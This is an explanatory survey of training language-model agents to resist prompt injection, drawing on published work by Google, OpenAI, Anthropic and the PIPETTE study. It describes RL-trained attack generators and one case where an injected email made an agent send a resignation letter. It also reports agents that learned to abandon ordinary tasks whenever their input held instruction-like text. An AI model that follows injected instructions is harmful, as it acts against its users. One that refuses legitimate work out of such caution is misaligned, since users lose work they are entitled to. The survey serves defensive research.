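| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. That is a drop of 47 percentage points, or a little over half, though Shi and colleagues call it a reduction of about 47%. The improvement was greatest against Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens. The other two attacks use ordinary language, and one of them still nearly always succeeded with the calendar tool.

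The table compares two generations of the model, which differ in many ways besides this training. Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability probably made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. If so, the training did more than the table shows. But the same three attackers helped produce the training data, so the results may not hold for unfamiliar attacks.

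On 1,799 prompts with injections written for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had used only this less demanding test.

They found no noticeable loss of usefulness, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on a public leaderboard, which matched those of other top models. This makes a large loss unlikely, but there could still be a small loss on particular tasks.

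Google uses other defenses alongside this training. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the success rate of the strongest calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the reduction in this test came from the warning rather than the training. The warning would be hard to use in a real product because it tells the model not to reveal private information, which users sometimes want an assistant to share with people they trust.

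### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types in a user's browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent with prompt injections. The attacking model can test an injection on a simulated agent and revise it before submitting a final version. It also has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders.

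One attack it found was an email instructing the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trains new versions of its Atlas agent on the attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, it had released a version trained this way to all Atlas users. OpenAI gives no attack success rates or measurements of usefulness, so outsiders cannot tell from its account how much the training helped. It expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

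### Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic trains its Claude models by reinforcement learning on prompt injections placed in simulated web pages, and rewards the model for recognising the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them. An Anthropic help page lists this training among the protections of its browser agent, along with classifiers that scan for injections, limits on what the agent may do and requests for the user's approval.

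When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared four models by the share of attacks that succeeded. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and combined techniques known to work.

| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
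| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without the improved safeguards, Opus 4.5 was considerably more robust than the other models, but the safeguards made a bigger difference. They reduced successful attacks on every model by at least 80%, and even Sonnet 4 with them was safer than Opus 4.5 without them. The table doesn't show how much of Opus 4.5's advantage came from training on injections, since the models differ in other ways too.

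An attacker's chance of success can depend strongly on the task and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

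Later models did better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests before release, Anthropic says the largest gains in its tests of agents were in resisting prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an outside benchmark in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

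The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-agent test scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, it would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on the outside benchmark. The model also outperformed its predecessor on most tests of ability. Robustness and usefulness therefore improved together, although a model trained without injections might have been slightly more useful.

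Adaptive attackers still defeat many trained defences, and in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) no model resisted all of them.

### More attacks, but a weaker defence

Developers who train on generated attacks have to decide which ones to collect. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that using the attacker that succeeds most often can produce a weaker defence.

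The published attack generators RL-Hammer and PISmith both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. In a comparison, each attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks against Qwen3-4B and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy actions recorded when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, it chose its own actions and received a reward if it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested the trained models against three attacks not used in training, on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, and recorded the highest of the three attack success rates. The table gives these rates as numbers of hijacked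 tasks. Its last column is for a third generator, which He and colleagues designed.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The largest difference was for Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, where the worst-case hijack rate was 47.5% after training on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. The other three differences were only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. For Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so those setups hardly test whether a larger collection helps.

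Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore higher than they would be on typical tasks.

He and colleagues think both generators found a few tricks that worked and then kept rewording them. A generator gets the same reward for a reworded trick as for a new one. Both generators have rules meant to encourage variety, but the rules reward different wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its rule by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

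Their own generator sorts successful attacks by technique and pays an extra reward for new techniques. If $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, and $E$ measures from 0 to 1 how fully the known techniques explain it, the extra reward is

$$r=s\,(1-E)$$

A successful attack scores 0.1 if earlier techniques explain almost all of it ($E=0.9$) and 0.8 if they explain little of it ($E=0.2$). The list of techniques grows during training, so repeating a new trick soon brings a low score.

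This generator produced the best defence in all four setups. It also produced the largest collections, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-8B, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The results fit the idea that variety matters more than number, but they do not prove it. A language model judged the extent to which known techniques explained each attack, and the researchers did not check its ratings against human judgements.

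### Keeping the agent useful

The same study shows that training on injections can make an agent less useful. Without any attack, Llama-8B completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks before supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15 afterward. Agents trained this way can learn to stop working whenever the material they read contains something that looks like an instruction, which prevents the attack but leaves the user's task undone.

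Reinforcement learning usually did less damage, but it gives the agent the same zero reward for obeying the attacker as for giving up on the user's task. He and colleagues therefore added a reward for each token the agent writes. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, so the method can compare how likely the agent is to write a token $y$ after being told to ignore the injection and after being told to follow it:

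$$r(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid\text{ignore the injection})}{P(y\mid\text{follow the injection})}$$

If the first word of a command to send money has a probability of 1% in the first case and 50% in the second, its reward is log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. The agent thus learns which words led to the failure, not only that the attempt failed. The method also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves something the user asked for.

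After this training, Llama-8B completed 40 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed 63, up from 60. Standard attacks hijacked each model less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept revising their injections succeeded more often, on up to 4 of the 40 difficult tasks.

This suggests that Google's finding of no noticeable loss depends on how developers train the model, since simple versions of the same idea made small models much worse. The study covered models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and does not show that any company has deployed this method.

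### Is this self-play?

In self-play, an attacking model and a defending model learn together, each against the latest version of the other. It is the neural-network version of the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues ran with naive Bayes in 2004. In Self-RedTeam, a research method from 2025, one language model plays both roles, writing harmful requests and learning to respond to them safely.

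In theory, a defender at a Nash equilibrium of such a game would be safe against every attack the attacker could write, but training may never reach that equilibrium.

The deployed systems use simpler arrangements. Google collected attacks and then trained Gemini on the resulting data. OpenAI comes closest to self-play because it repeatedly finds new attacks and retrains the agent against its best attacker, but it does not say that the attacker and agent learn simultaneously or approach an equilibrium. PIPETTE, which is only research, trains its attacker against a fixed model and then trains the defender on the resulting attacks.

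DataSentinel, an explicitly game-theoretic detector trained against an attacker who adapts to it, did poorly when He and colleagues tested it. Across five standard attacks, it reduced the average hijack rate only from 33% to 23% for Qwen3-4B and from 13% to 12% for Llama-8B. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 62% to 58% for Qwen3-4B and from 40% to 34% for Llama-8B. PIPETTE's training did much better on both measures without solving for an equilibrium.

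### Why did language-model developers adopt it?

Google's reason is the best documented. Shi and colleagues say Google included their data in Gemini's training because of the finding that adversarial training doesn't have to make a model worse. This decision fits Samsinger and colleagues' rule for when a robust model is worth using, because if robustness doesn't make the model worse, it is worth having even when attacks are rare.

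There is also written evidence that robustness affects what developers can sell. Shi and colleagues warn that without strong protection against injections, developers will be able to use agents in fewer settings. Anthropic says its progress on injections informed its decision to offer its browser extension to all Max plan subscribers. Robust training helps a developer in this position gain customers as well as avoid losses.

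Developers can see the attacks, since Google based its tests partly on publicly reported ones and OpenAI's own attacker found the ones that prompted its December update. It is less clear whether attacks have caused serious losses so far. The three companies describe what an agent could do after an injection, such as leaking confidential email or sending money, but their accounts of this training do not report actual losses. Fear of such losses probably influenced the companies, but this is an inference.

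Another plausible reason is that the developers already had the necessary equipment and staff. All three companies use reinforcement learning in this work. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning suits attacks that unfold over many steps, and that its attacker improves as its general models improve. None of the companies says it adopted adversarial training because reinforcement learning was already in place, but adding injections to an existing training process must be much easier than building one from nothing, as a company that uses boosted trees would have to do.

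Scale is a weaker explanation for why language-model developers would adopt the method when other security teams did not. Serving many users with one model does spread the cost of training, and OpenAI could protect every Atlas user by releasing one new version of the agent. But Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's antivirus models also serve enormous numbers of people, so scale cannot explain the difference.

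A more convincing difference, though also an inference, is that injections are easy to turn into training examples. An attack on a language model is a piece of text, so a criminal could use anything the attacking model writes. Finding an attack that works may take many runs of the model, but each attempt is much easier to check than altered malware because the developer can automatically test whether a simulated agent sends the email or makes the payment.

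Finally, robust training can be worthwhile for these developers even if it does not stop every attack. Google's attackers spent less than $10 to create a highly effective injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a research test on an open model with 27 billion parameters, *SecPO* cut the success rate of attacks to about a tenth and raised the average cost of those that succeeded from $5.92 to $34.90. An attacker trying to steal one company's secrets would pay that, but it could deter someone who needs a new injection for every victim and expects to earn only a few dollars from each.
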